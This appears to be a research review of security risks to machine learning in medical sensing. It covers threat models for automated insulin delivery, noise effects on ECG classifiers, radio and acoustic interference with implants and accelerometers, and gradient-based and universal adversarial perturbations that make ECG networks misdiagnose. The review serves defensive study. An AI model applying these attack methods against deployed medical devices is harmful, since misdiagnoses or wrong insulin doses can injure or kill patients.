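# Noise, false data injection, replay and privacy attacks on machine learning in sensing and healthcare

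## How a sensor reading becomes a medical decision, and where it can be attacked

Machine learning models are programs that derive their rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Many medical devices now use them to interpret sensor readings of the body, such as heartbeats, breathing or blood glucose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) counted 521 such devices on the October 2022 list of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for the American market. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) put the number for 2024 above 1,000. A deployed model is a trained model that receives live inputs and whose outputs a person or machine acts on. A sensor stream is the sequence of readings that one or more sensors send to the model over time.

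An attacker can add noise to a deployed model's input, inject false readings, replay an old recording as though it were current, or extract private facts about the people whose records trained the model. Noise, injection and replay affect the model's reliability, which is how well it keeps giving correct outputs under the conditions of use, including attacks. Trustworthiness means both reliability and the protection of the people whose data the model uses.

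### From glucose reading to insulin dose

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose, so patients have to supply it themselves. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and transmits the value by Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone. The app displays the value, adds recent insulin doses, mealtimes and carbohydrates eaten, and sends all of it over the internet to a model on a cloud server. The model predicts the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system uses that prediction to calculate an insulin dose. The phone then shows the dose to the patient or passes it to an insulin pump.

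When the pump delivers the dose without waiting for the patient, the system forms a loop, because the insulin changes the glucose level that the sensor measures next. Engineers call this system an artificial pancreas. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) lists its parts as a continuous glucose monitor, a control algorithm and a pump, and notes that patients often still intervene manually, for instance to cover a meal.

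The insulin dose depends on the patient's glucose level. Elnawawy and colleagues treat anything below 70 to 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as too low, 80 to 125 as normal, and anything above 125 in a fasting patient, or above 180 two hours after a meal, as too high. A patient needs insulin when glucose is high and must not get any when it is low. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which presents an insulin delivery system built to withstand attack, reports that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and the body may take six hours to absorb a dose fully. An attacker who wants to do serious harm quickly therefore has to make a low or normal glucose level look high.

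Products differ in how much of this chain uses machine learning. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system used a deep neural network, the many-layered kind of model behind most recent advances in AI. Some used simpler statistical methods such as linear regression, whose decisions people can check against physiology. At least one product that only recommends a dose already used neural networks, an insulin dose predictor that Elnawawy and colleagues examined. A person still has to act on its recommendation, though a patient at home may have little to check it against.

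### Points of attack along the chain

The first point of attack is the sensor. Faults in a glucose meter's firmware, its built-in software, can allow an outsider to change the values it sends, and electromagnetic radiation can disturb the measurement. Venugopalan and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't tamper with the equipment. Someone serves the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, in a restaurant for example, so that accurate readings lead the model to a bad dose.

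An attacker within radio range can get between the sensor and the phone, then read, change or replay the readings sent between them. The phone stores the readings with the patient's meals and doses, so malware on it can copy or alter these data. The data travel from the phone to the cloud through routers and networks that neither the patient nor the model's maker controls.

Attackers can also target the model itself. Its supplier, or someone who tampered with it before delivery, may have planted hidden logic that produces a dangerous dose under chosen conditions. Anyone who can send the model inputs and see its outputs can use them to learn about its training data. The training store holds the past records from which the maker builds the model and, in many systems, periodically retrains it. An attacker who gets false records into the store changes the model's later behaviour for every patient.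 Attackers may also want to steal data. *Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* (Batista, Moncusi and colleagues, 2021), which follows health data from sensor through wireless link to storage, notes that medical data can fetch a high price on the black market.

Researchers rarely defend the whole chain. Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the pump and cloud server are secure, and study false readings that arrive from the sensor side. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor and its communications are secure, and distrust the model and the pump's driver software. Each assumption is reasonable for the problem being studied, but results that rely on it don't show that the rest of the chain is secure.

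Weaknesses in different components can also combine to make an attack more effective. Suppose a flaw lets an outsider read the commands going to the pump but not change them. An engineer who assesses the pump alone will rate the flaw as minor. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that in the assembled system, an attacker can use the same flaw to learn how the model responds to each reading, and then choose false glucose values that succeed more often and with smaller changes to the readings.

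### Parts from several makers

Such combinations are hard to foresee in medicine because no single company builds the whole system. A patient installs an app from one firm, pairs it with a glucose monitor from a second and a pump from a third, and runs it on a phone from a fourth. One commercial diabetes app works with nine continuous monitors and every approved finger-prick meter. Two users of the same app can therefore have different vulnerabilities, and the company designing the machine learning model doesn't know what they are. Hallajiyan and colleagues, whose paper presents a tool for finding injection scenarios, contrast this with cars, industrial control and ordinary home devices, where one manufacturer typically integrates the device with its cloud software. They don't measure this difference, but patients and clinics without security training do often make the final connections after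 the sale.

Some products have fewer connections between components. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* examines a Medtronic closed-loop system in which the controller and pump are a single device, so there is no exposed link between them. GlucOS, by contrast, lets users load their own model and choose their pump, so its designers treat both the model and the pump driver as possibly hostile.

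Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed public documents on 20 FDA-authorised devices from 13 medical specialties to see how manufacturers deal with the problem. They list no risk assessment guideline for 11 of the devices, and even manufacturers that did consider security seldom looked at the peripherals. The developers of one program for detecting diabetic eye disease had assessed their software with some care, but the retinal camera that feeds it came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that a wrong output from 8 of the 20 devices could be fatal.

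These counts need caution because the documents are summaries, and a manufacturer may have done more than it published. The researchers also had to guess the type of model in several devices, and they say that a published attack on a type of model does not prove that a device using it is vulnerable.

Physiology also varies so much among healthy and sick people that a false reading can look like a real one from an unusual patient. A doctor without the patient's history may not notice anything wrong.

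### What attackers want and what they know

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker may violate. Integrity means that data and outputs are correct and nobody has tampered with them. An attacker who changes a reading from 75 to 190 violates integrity. Availability means that the system responds when somebody needs it, and an attacker can violate it by blocking the sensor's radio signal. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn the information, for example that a certain person has diabetes.

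Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep integrity and availability but replace confidentiality with privacy. Their report (AI 100-2) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The change to privacy makes sense because a model's answers may disclose something about a hospital's records even if the hospital encrypted them throughout training and nobody ever read them without permission. Privacy here also covers theft of the model's design or learned numerical weights.

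The taxonomy also sorts attackers by capability. Anyone who controls the sensor, the radio link, the phone or the network can control testing data, which are the inputs to a model already in use. Controlling training data requires access to the training store or to a device that feeds it over a long period. Query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, may require only an account. The remaining capabilities are control of the model's parameters, control of its source code, and "label limit", which is whether the attacker can also set the labels on training records, such as the diagnosis attached to a heart trace.

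Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but think defences should be tested against white-box attacks because these show the worst case. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get past it. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences that withstood earlier attacks.

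These labels describe an attacker's knowledge of the model but not of the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to the model's structure, parameters or training set and can change only the glucose monitor's readings. However, this attacker can also read the patient's meals and insulin doses from a compromised phone, so the term "black-box" is correct but understates the attacker's capabilities.

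### Measuring the damage

Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever it predicts low glucose within the next half hour, and 1,000 predictions turn out as follows. The counts are invented.

| | Low glucose followed | No low glucose followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here only 45 of 140, or 32%, because non-cases far outnumber cases. With 10 true cases instead of 50 and the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would drop to about 8%. The same measures apply to an attack detector, where the "cases" are tampered readings, which are presumably even rarer than true medical cases.

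Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can hide an attack almost entirely. If an attacker suppresses 20 of the 45 correct alarms in the table, sensitivity falls to 50%, but accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. A model that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95%.

Researchers usually evaluate a model that predicts a number by its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. Before the attack by Elnawawy and colleagues, the published glucose model they targeted had an average RMSE of 18.2 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes ahead and 31.7 mg/dL for 60 minutes ahead, a baseline for judging any attack. Because the differences are squared, RMSE treats a prediction that is 30 mg/dL too high the same as one that is 30 mg/dL too low, although only the first could lead to an insulin overdose. Venugopalan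 and colleagues use a clinical measure, the share of time patients spend in low glucose, and aim to keep it below 4%, the limit that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

### Where the grouping comes from

The habit of naming noise, replay, injection and privacy attacks together can be traced to *Sensitivity of Machine Learning Approaches to Fake and Untrusted Data* (Marulli, Marrone and Verde, 2022), which compares models on clean and corrupted health signals. The paper opens with a list of attacks that affect the reliability and trustworthiness of machine learning: noise, privacy invasion, replay, false data injection and evasion. Its next sentence adds poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from.

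The list in this report's title is a useful reminder of what can go wrong, but it mixes different kinds of items, and a single attack can fall under several of them. The NIST taxonomy divides attacks on predictive models mainly into evasion (changing the input of a deployed model so that it errs), poisoning and privacy attacks. Its index has no entry for noise, replay or false data injection.

| Item in the 2022 list | What the word describes | Nearest place in the NIST taxonomy |
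|---|---|---|
| Noise | A form of corruption | Evasion or poisoning, if deliberate |
| False data injection | A way in | Evasion on live readings, poisoning on training records |
| Replay | A way in | Evasion, loosely |
| Privacy invasion | A goal | Privacy attacks |
| Evasion | An effect on a deployed model | Evasion |

Privacy invasion matches the NIST category of privacy attacks, except for eavesdropping. Inferring from a model's answers that a patient's record was in its training data is a privacy attack in the NIST sense, but listening in on the Bluetooth link is an ordinary cyberattack, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies. The NIST categories also cover only part of false data injection. Breaking into the link is a conventional attack, but feeding the model false values is evasion if they arrive as live input and poisoning if they arrive as training data.

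Replay fits the definition of an evasion attack less well. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as slightly modifying a sample so that the model misinterprets it. A replayed glucose trace needs no modification, and the model may interpret it correctly, but the trace comes from the wrong time. Their real-world examples of evasion are broader than their definition, however, and include attempts to pass a face recognition check with images or videos of other people, which comes close to presenting a genuine recording in the wrong place.

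The taxonomy's breadth also helps in classifying noise. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. If blurring an image counts as evasion, so does deliberately feeding crude noise into a sensor. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, so it does not cover unintended interference, even though that interference can lead to the same wrong dose for a patient.

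## Background noise and interference in sensor signals

Noise is the part of a sensor reading that doesn't come from the quantity being measured. Both a loose electrode and a radio transmitter held near a patient's cable produce noise. An adversarial perturbation is different because an attacker computes it to make a particular model err. Most experiments on noise in body signals use the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin.

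### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers express the strength of a signal relative to the noise as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), usually in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

The power of a trace is the average of its squared values. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, the noise has about 32% of the signal's power (10^(−5/10) ≈ 0.316). Amplitude, the size of the swings, is proportional to the square root of power, so the noise has about 56% of the signal's amplitude (√0.316 ≈ 0.562).

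| SNR | Noise power relative to signal | Noise amplitude relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.4% | 6% |
| 12 dB | 6% | 25% |
| 10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| 6 dB | 25% | 50% |
| 5 dB | 32% | 56% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
| −6 dB | about 400% | about 200% |

*Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) takes 10 dB as the average level of muscle noise in patients who move while wearing a monitor. Because a decibel figure is an average, two noises with the same SNR can do very different damage, depending on when they occur and which frequencies they occupy.

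### How noise distorts a heart trace

Each heartbeat produces a series of waves on the ECG. The small P wave appears when the heart's upper chambers activate, the tall, narrow QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave when the ventricles recover. The R peak is the highest point of the QRS complex. Some models use the shape of the waves, while others use only the times between R peaks. The variation in these times is called heart rate variability.

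Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole ECG trace caused by breathing and body movement. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* (2025) puts its frequency at 0.05 to 1 hertz, at the bottom of an ECG range of 0.05 to 45 hertz. Power-line hum is a fine, regular ripple at the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. Muscle contractions add irregular high-frequency noise that can hide the P wave.

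Movement can also disturb the contact between electrode and skin, which makes the trace jump. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, a public set of recordings for testing ECG software, describes this as the most troublesome noise. A jump can look like an ectopic beat, a heartbeat that starts in the wrong place, and simple filters can't easily remove it. Poor contact also weakens the heart signal. According to *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026), this makes QRS complexes harder to see, and errors in finding R peaks carry over into measurements of heart rate variability.

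A few missed beats can change such a model's input substantially. Suppose a heart beats perfectly regularly 75 times in a minute, with 800 milliseconds (ms) between beats, so the standard deviation of the intervals is zero. If noise hides two non-consecutive beats, two intervals double to 1,600 ms and the standard deviation rises to about 132 ms. Boulanger (2026), in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, gives a standard deviation above 100 ms as typical of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

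The 1984 MIT-BIH noise stress test lets researchers measure such effects under controlled conditions. Its creators recorded physically active volunteers with electrodes placed at points on the limbs where the heartbeat didn't show, and assembled half an hour each of baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion. They then added the electrode motion noise to two clean ECG recordings at six signal-to-noise ratios from 24 down to −6 dB, alternating two minutes of noise with two minutes of clean signal. Because the original recordings are clean, researchers know the correct label for every beat, even where the noise makes the trace unreadable.

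The 12 resulting ECG recordings come from only two originals, so they cover little of the variety among patients. Researchers therefore often mix the noise into other data. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025), for instance, adds random excerpts of all three noises to two heartbeat collections at 15 to 0 dB.

### Five classifiers with noisy voices and heartbeats

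Marulli and colleagues used these noise recordings in one half of their 2022 experiment. The other half extended an earlier study by the same researchers, Verde, Marulli and Marrone's *Exploring the impact of data poisoning attacks on machine learning model reliability*. In this half, classifiers had to recognise psychogenic dysphonia, a voice disorder with psychological causes, from recordings of people holding the vowel "a". The researchers took recordings of 91 patients and 91 healthy people from a German database and added crowd babble at 5 dB. The classifiers received measures such as pitch, its variation from cycle to cycle, and the proportion of breathy noise in the voice.

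For the ECG half, the researchers used 36 sleep recordings: 22 from patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who move suddenly or cry out while dreaming, and 14 from healthy people. They added baseline wander, at a level the paper doesn't give, and computed heart rate variability for the classifiers.

The five classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two groups; BayesNet, which calculates probabilities; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; k-nearest neighbours, which looks for the most similar training examples; and AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules. The researchers tested each one with clean data throughout, with noise in both the training and test data, and with noise only in the training data. The table shows accuracy on the test data.

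| Classifier | Voice: clean | Voice: noisy throughout | Voice: noisy training only | ECG: clean | ECG: noisy throughout | ECG: noisy training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 75.0% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| BayesNet | 77.8% | 69.4% | 61.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Random forest | 75.0% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 66.7% | 58.3% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
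| AdaBoost | 72.2% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

The largest change in the voice results was in sensitivity, which accuracy alone does not show. When only the training data were noisy, the random forest's sensitivity fell from 83.3% to 38.9%, while its specificity rose from 66.7% to 94.4%. The percentages imply a test set of 18 patients and 18 healthy people, so the forest recognised 7 patients instead of 15 and classified almost everyone else as healthy. BayesNet's sensitivity fell further, from 83.3% to 22.2%.

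One possible explanation is that crowd noise made all the training voices rougher, so that clean voices looked healthy by comparison. Marulli and colleagues don't test this, but the area under the ROC curve they report is consistent with it. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, and for the random forest it fell only from 0.855 to 0.792. The model still ranked patients above healthy people fairly well, but its cut-off no longer suited the clean voices.

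The ECG results are much weaker evidence. All the accuracies are multiples of 12.5%, which implies a test set of eight people, five patients and three healthy. The SVM's fall from 75.0% to 62.5% therefore means it misclassified one more person. For a classifier that gets seven of eight people right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. Marulli and colleagues conclude that the random forest was the most resilient of the five classifiers, but eight people are too few to rank them.

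The healthy people in the ECG data were also much younger than the patients, with an average age of 32 compared with 71. Heart rate variability declines with age, so the classifiers may have partly learned to separate young people from old. The two voice groups differed in age too, averaging 33 and 50 years.

The paper's text also contradicts its tables. The text reports no loss of accuracy, sensitivity or specificity for the SVM and random forest when only the ECG training data were noisy. The table shows both models losing 12.5 points of accuracy and 20 points of sensitivity, which again corresponds to one patient.

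A more basic limitation is that no scenario feeds noisy input to a model trained on clean data, which is what happens when someone disturbs a deployed model's sensor. The text describes the second scenario only as a test on poisoned data, but the table captions place noise in both the training and test sets, and the training accuracies match those of the third scenario. The researchers also didn't choose the noise to do the most damage, so their experiment measures tolerance to ordinary noise more than resistance to an attacker.

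### Interference by radio and sound

An attacker can add noise to a sensor without breaking into its software, because radio waves induce small voltages in any wire they reach. Digital components work at several volts, so these voltages usually don't affect them. A heart signal is only about a thousandth of a volt on the skin, so the induced voltage can be large enough to distort it. The interference enters before the device converts the signal to numbers, so encrypting the data afterwards doesn't help.

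In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of electromagnetic interference on three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. A pacemaker stimulates the heart when it senses no beat, and a defibrillator delivers a shock when it senses a dangerous rhythm. In open air, a transmitter of about 10 watts stopped the devices from pacing at median maximum distances of 0.7 to 1.6 metres, depending on the device. It also made one defibrillator deliver shocks from 1.7 metres away.

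The range shrank in salt water, which conducts electricity much as the body does. The researchers couldn't stop the pacing when the devices and leads were fully submerged, and they had to come within 5 centimetres to stop it when only the tips of the leads were in the water. They concluded that their results didn't reveal an urgent public health risk. The devices they could date came from 2005 to 2007, so the distances may not apply to current implants.

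The same researchers connected an external ECG machine to a patient simulator that was producing ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. They disconnected two of the leads, placed them within 5 centimetres of the antenna and transmitted an artificial heartbeat. The machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. This shows that interference can imitate a healthy rhythm at very short range, but not that it could do so from across a hospital room.

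Sound can disturb accelerometers, the motion sensors in phones and fitness trackers. They contain a tiny weight on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes the weight vibrate. *Siren Song* (2025), which attacks the motion sensors of virtual reality headsets, models the reading as the true acceleration plus a weakened copy of the acoustic vibration. The device samples this sum at fixed intervals. If the vibration is much faster than the sampling, the samples can show a slow movement that never happened.

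In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could bias the output of 75% of the models and control the output of 65%, and they used a five-dollar speaker to add false steps to a fitness tracker. Such interference could do more harm in healthcare, because some medical machine learning models use an accelerometer to judge whether a heart trace is reliable.

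### Shielding and other hardware defences

Foo Kune and colleagues also measured how much hardware defences weaken the interference. A conductive coating on a webcam reduced it by more than 40 dB, even with large holes for the lens, buttons and microphone. An attacker would need 10,000 times the power to overcome a 40 dB reduction. A pacemaker lead with two conductors reduced the interference by 30 dB, because the device measures only the difference between them, which cancels any signal that reaches both equally. A filter that blocked frequencies far above the sensor's range weakened a high-frequency attack by more than 40 dB. Implants already had such filters, but the researchers got past them by transmitting within the frequency range of the heartbeat, where a filter would also remove the signal the device needs.

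A device can also measure the interference separately. *Transduction Shield* (2021) proposes a dummy sensor circuit that is as vulnerable to radio interference as the real one but insensitive to the quantity being measured. Any signal the dummy picks up must be interference, which the system can detect and correct for.

Foo Kune and colleagues suggest that an implant could similarly use its communication antenna to estimate the false signal and subtract it. If doubt remains, the implant could send a weak pulse just after a supposed heartbeat. Heart muscle that has just contracted can't contract again for a short time, so a response would mean that the heartbeat was false or that interference was still present. The researchers tested this idea only on a simulated heart.

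### Filtering and denoising

Software filters work well when the noise and heartbeat occupy different frequencies. Boulanger's system keeps the ECG between 0.5 and 40 hertz, which removes most baseline wander and power-line hum. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) estimates baseline wander with a median filter and subtracts it. After this step, wander down to 6 dB had almost no effect on how well the model classified 5,374 heartbeats. Marulli and colleagues' ECG experiment thus used the noise that is easiest to remove, and their paper describes no filtering before the heart rate measurements.

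Filtering can also damage the signal. *Enhancing Imbalanced Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) warns that low-pass filters, which block high frequencies, may flatten the waves of the ECG. Under strong noise, some methods based on wavelets (short wave patterns that represent a signal at several scales) create false ripples around the QRS complex. These distortions may cause errors in a model that relies on wave shapes.

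Neural networks that learn to reconstruct a clean trace can handle stronger noise. *DCPA-SNN, Direct-Coding-Physics-Aware Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports that its network improved the SNR by 12 dB when muscle noise was at −6 dB, and that software then found 98.7% of the R peaks. The resulting SNR of about 6 dB is still low enough for noise to obscure the P and T waves. *From wrist to heart* (2026), a review of wearable heart monitors, cites a 2020 study in which denoising raised the accuracy of R-peak detection in armband recordings from 61% to 92%. The review adds that most such studies measure only signal quality, so it is unclear whether patients get fewer false alarms.

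### Training on noisy data

Developers can also add noise to the training data so that the model learns to cope with it. Boulanger trained a model to separate normal heartbeats from arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms) at 24, 12 and 6 dB. Its accuracy was 99.5% on clean signals and 88.2% at −6 dB, a level absent from training. Boulanger describes this as 46% better than training at a single noise level. By contrast, the random forest of Marulli and colleagues failed on clean voices after training on noisy ones. Together, these results suggest that the training data should cover the full range of conditions the model will meet.

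Boulanger's model also uses accelerometer data, so that it can discount apparent arrhythmias when the patient is moving. The reported false positive rate is 0.09%. If this applies to single beats, the model would still raise about 90 false alarms a day for a heart that beats 100,000 times. An attacker who used sound to simulate movement in the accelerometer data might also get the model to discount a real arrhythmia. Boulanger's tests covered noise and everyday activities, but not this attack.

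Average results can hide poor performance on rare conditions. In *DeepArrhythmia*, random noise across all frequencies made almost no difference down to 12 dB. At 6 dB, performance dropped mainly on beats that start in the ventricles, which the model recognises by their shape, and on two rare classes. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* (2026) found a similar pattern with a mixture of muscle and movement noise. At 0 dB, its model's F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) for atrial fibrillation fell from 0.857 to 0.795, and performance dropped most on the classes with the fewest training examples.

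Almost all these results come from adding noise to clean recordings, which can be a lenient test. In *From one to twelve* (2026), which reconstructs a full hospital ECG from a single pair of electrodes, random noise at 10 dB slightly raised the average correlation between the reconstruction and the true ECG, from 0.673 to 0.686. The paper warns that simulated noise can't replace tests on real wearable recordings. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) instead graded existing hospital recordings by quality and found that a classifier for atrial fibrillation made more errors on the poorer ones.

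### Signal-quality checks

A system can also check the quality of each stretch of signal and skip the bad ones. Kalpande, Sahu and Lone (2025), in *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources*, trained noise detectors on measures of heart rate variability and tested them across four datasets. Average accuracy was above 90%, even on datasets not used in training.

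Abnormal heart rhythms can look like noise. The quality check in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) accepted 98.2% of the signal from three recordings of normal rhythm and 2.2% of pure noise. It accepted only 76.9% of the signal in a database of arrhythmias, and 51.2% for a group of rare abnormal rhythms. Some of the rejected signal may have been noisy, but the paper reports that the model tends to fail when the heartbeat has an unusual shape. Such a check therefore discards more data from patients with abnormal rhythms, who are the ones who most need monitoring.

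A more lenient check lets through more false alarms. Boulanger cites studies of intensive care units in which 85 to 99% of arrhythmia alarms were false, so staff grew used to ignoring them. A stricter check misses arrhythmias that occur while the patient is moving.

An attacker could exploit a strict check by adding enough noise to make the system discard the signal. *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (Cai and Venkatasubramanian, 2018) excludes arbitrary noise because patients and carers would notice it immediately, ignore the readings and inspect the sensor. This is plausible when someone is watching the trace, but less plausible for a patient asleep at home or for a ward where noisy signals are routine. Even when someone notices, the patient goes unmonitored until the noise stops, so the attacker has still disrupted the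 availability of monitoring.

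## Noise computed to mislead a model

An adversarial perturbation can do far more harm than random noise of the same power, because the attacker chooses the direction of every small change. The difference is easy to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and bases its diagnosis on whether the score passes a cut-off.

Suppose the model has n inputs with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative, and a disturbance changes every input by ε. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the rest. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total shift is n × w × ε. If each input is instead raised or lowered at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is only √n × w × ε. The attacker's shift is therefore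 √n times as large, or about 32 times for 1,000 ECG samples, which cover a few seconds of recording.

Random noise would need 32 times the amplitude, and so 1,000 times the power (30 dB more), to shift the score as far. A computed perturbation at 40 dB would therefore affect this model as much as random noise typically does at 10 dB. Neural networks often take thousands of inputs and respond approximately linearly to very small changes, although they aren't linear overall.

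### Two gradient methods

An attacker finds the right signs for a neural network using the same mathematics that developers use to train it. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how far the model's output f(x) for the input x is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss rises as each input increases. Developers adjust the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

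The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attacker runs the model on the recording, computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves each sample up or down by ε. For a linear model, no other change of at most ε per sample works better. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so signs that were right at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step.

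Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵢ = Clip(xᵢ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ₋₁), y))), starting from x₀ = x

After each step, the clip function keeps every sample within ε of its original value. To get a particular wrong diagnosis, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

Both methods require a white-box attacker, but attackers without that access have alternatives. Models trained for the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation computed on one often works on another. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) point out in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* that this makes black-box attacks practical. An attacker with query access can also estimate the gradient by changing inputs slightly and observing the scores, or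 search for errors using only the final diagnoses.

### Smooth changes to a heart trace

Body signals place extra demands on the attacker. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD left square steps in the ECG that no heart produces. They therefore computed a perturbation that stays smooth throughout:

x_adv(θ) = x + average over i of (θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ))

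Here θ is a raw perturbation, and ⊛ replaces each of its values with a weighted average of the neighbouring ones. K is a bell-shaped set of weights that covers s samples and has width σ. The researchers used five such sets, covering between 5 and 19 samples. PGD adjusts θ instead of the trace, so every step of the search includes the smoothing.

The attack targeted a 13-layer neural network trained on a public collection of 8,528 single-lead recordings of 9 to 60 seconds. The network sorted recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy. The attack changed no sample by more than about 10 microvolts, roughly a hundredth of the height of a typical R peak. The network then misdiagnosed 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. The attack steered recordings with atrial fibrillation towards "normal", an error that could leave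 a patient without protection against stroke.

Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and on average judged 246.5 to belong to the same class. When they tried to tell the altered recordings from the originals, they succeeded with 95% of the PGD examples and 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%. The smooth changes were therefore slightly detectable, but doctors in a clinic don't have the original for comparison. In *ECGadv* (2019), cardiologists gave every altered recording the same label as its original. Most volunteers in that study also found perturbations chosen for smoothness harder to notice than those chosen for a small sum of squared changes.

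The examples didn't depend on exact values either. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, Han and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 microvolts to the perturbations and smoothed them again. The altered perturbations still caused misdiagnoses for 87.6% of the successfully attacked recordings, so small measurement errors are unlikely to undo such an attack. However, the researchers altered stored files with full knowledge of the network, and didn't send the perturbations through electrodes or a monitor's filters.

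Models can tolerate much larger disturbances if these aren't computed to mislead them. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, movement noise lowered the F1 score by 0.1 to 0.2, and in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, performance stayed above 96% under random noise and distortion. The datasets and models differ from those of Han and colleagues, so these figures don't give a ratio comparable with the linear model's 32.

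### One perturbation for many recordings

Han and colleagues needed the whole recording to compute the change. But a monitor sends samples as they arrive, and an attacker can't alter samples the model has already received. One solution is a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed waveform that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any recording.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes an attack of this kind on spellers that let people write using their brain activity. The attackers computed noise waveforms from training data and applied them as soon as a recording began. They could make two types of speller output any character they chose, whatever the user intended.

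In the preprint *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) applied the idea to hospital ECGs with 12 leads (12 views of the heart from electrodes on the limbs and chest). They kept the perturbation below 15 hertz and smoothed it over about 50 milliseconds, so a filter that removes muscle noise or power-line hum would let most of it through. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and one chest lead, and up to 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads. These limits are 10 to 20 times the one Han and colleagues used.

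The waveform changed the diagnosis for 82.5% of recordings on the network used to compute it. On a second network with a different design, it succeeded for 58.1%, compared with 16.6% for an older method that smooths the perturbation only at the end. On a third design, the older method did slightly better, with 34.8% compared with 31.0%. Success rates on two other ECG collections were 29.2% and 35.4%. So an attacker who doesn't know the model would fail more than half the time in most of these tests.

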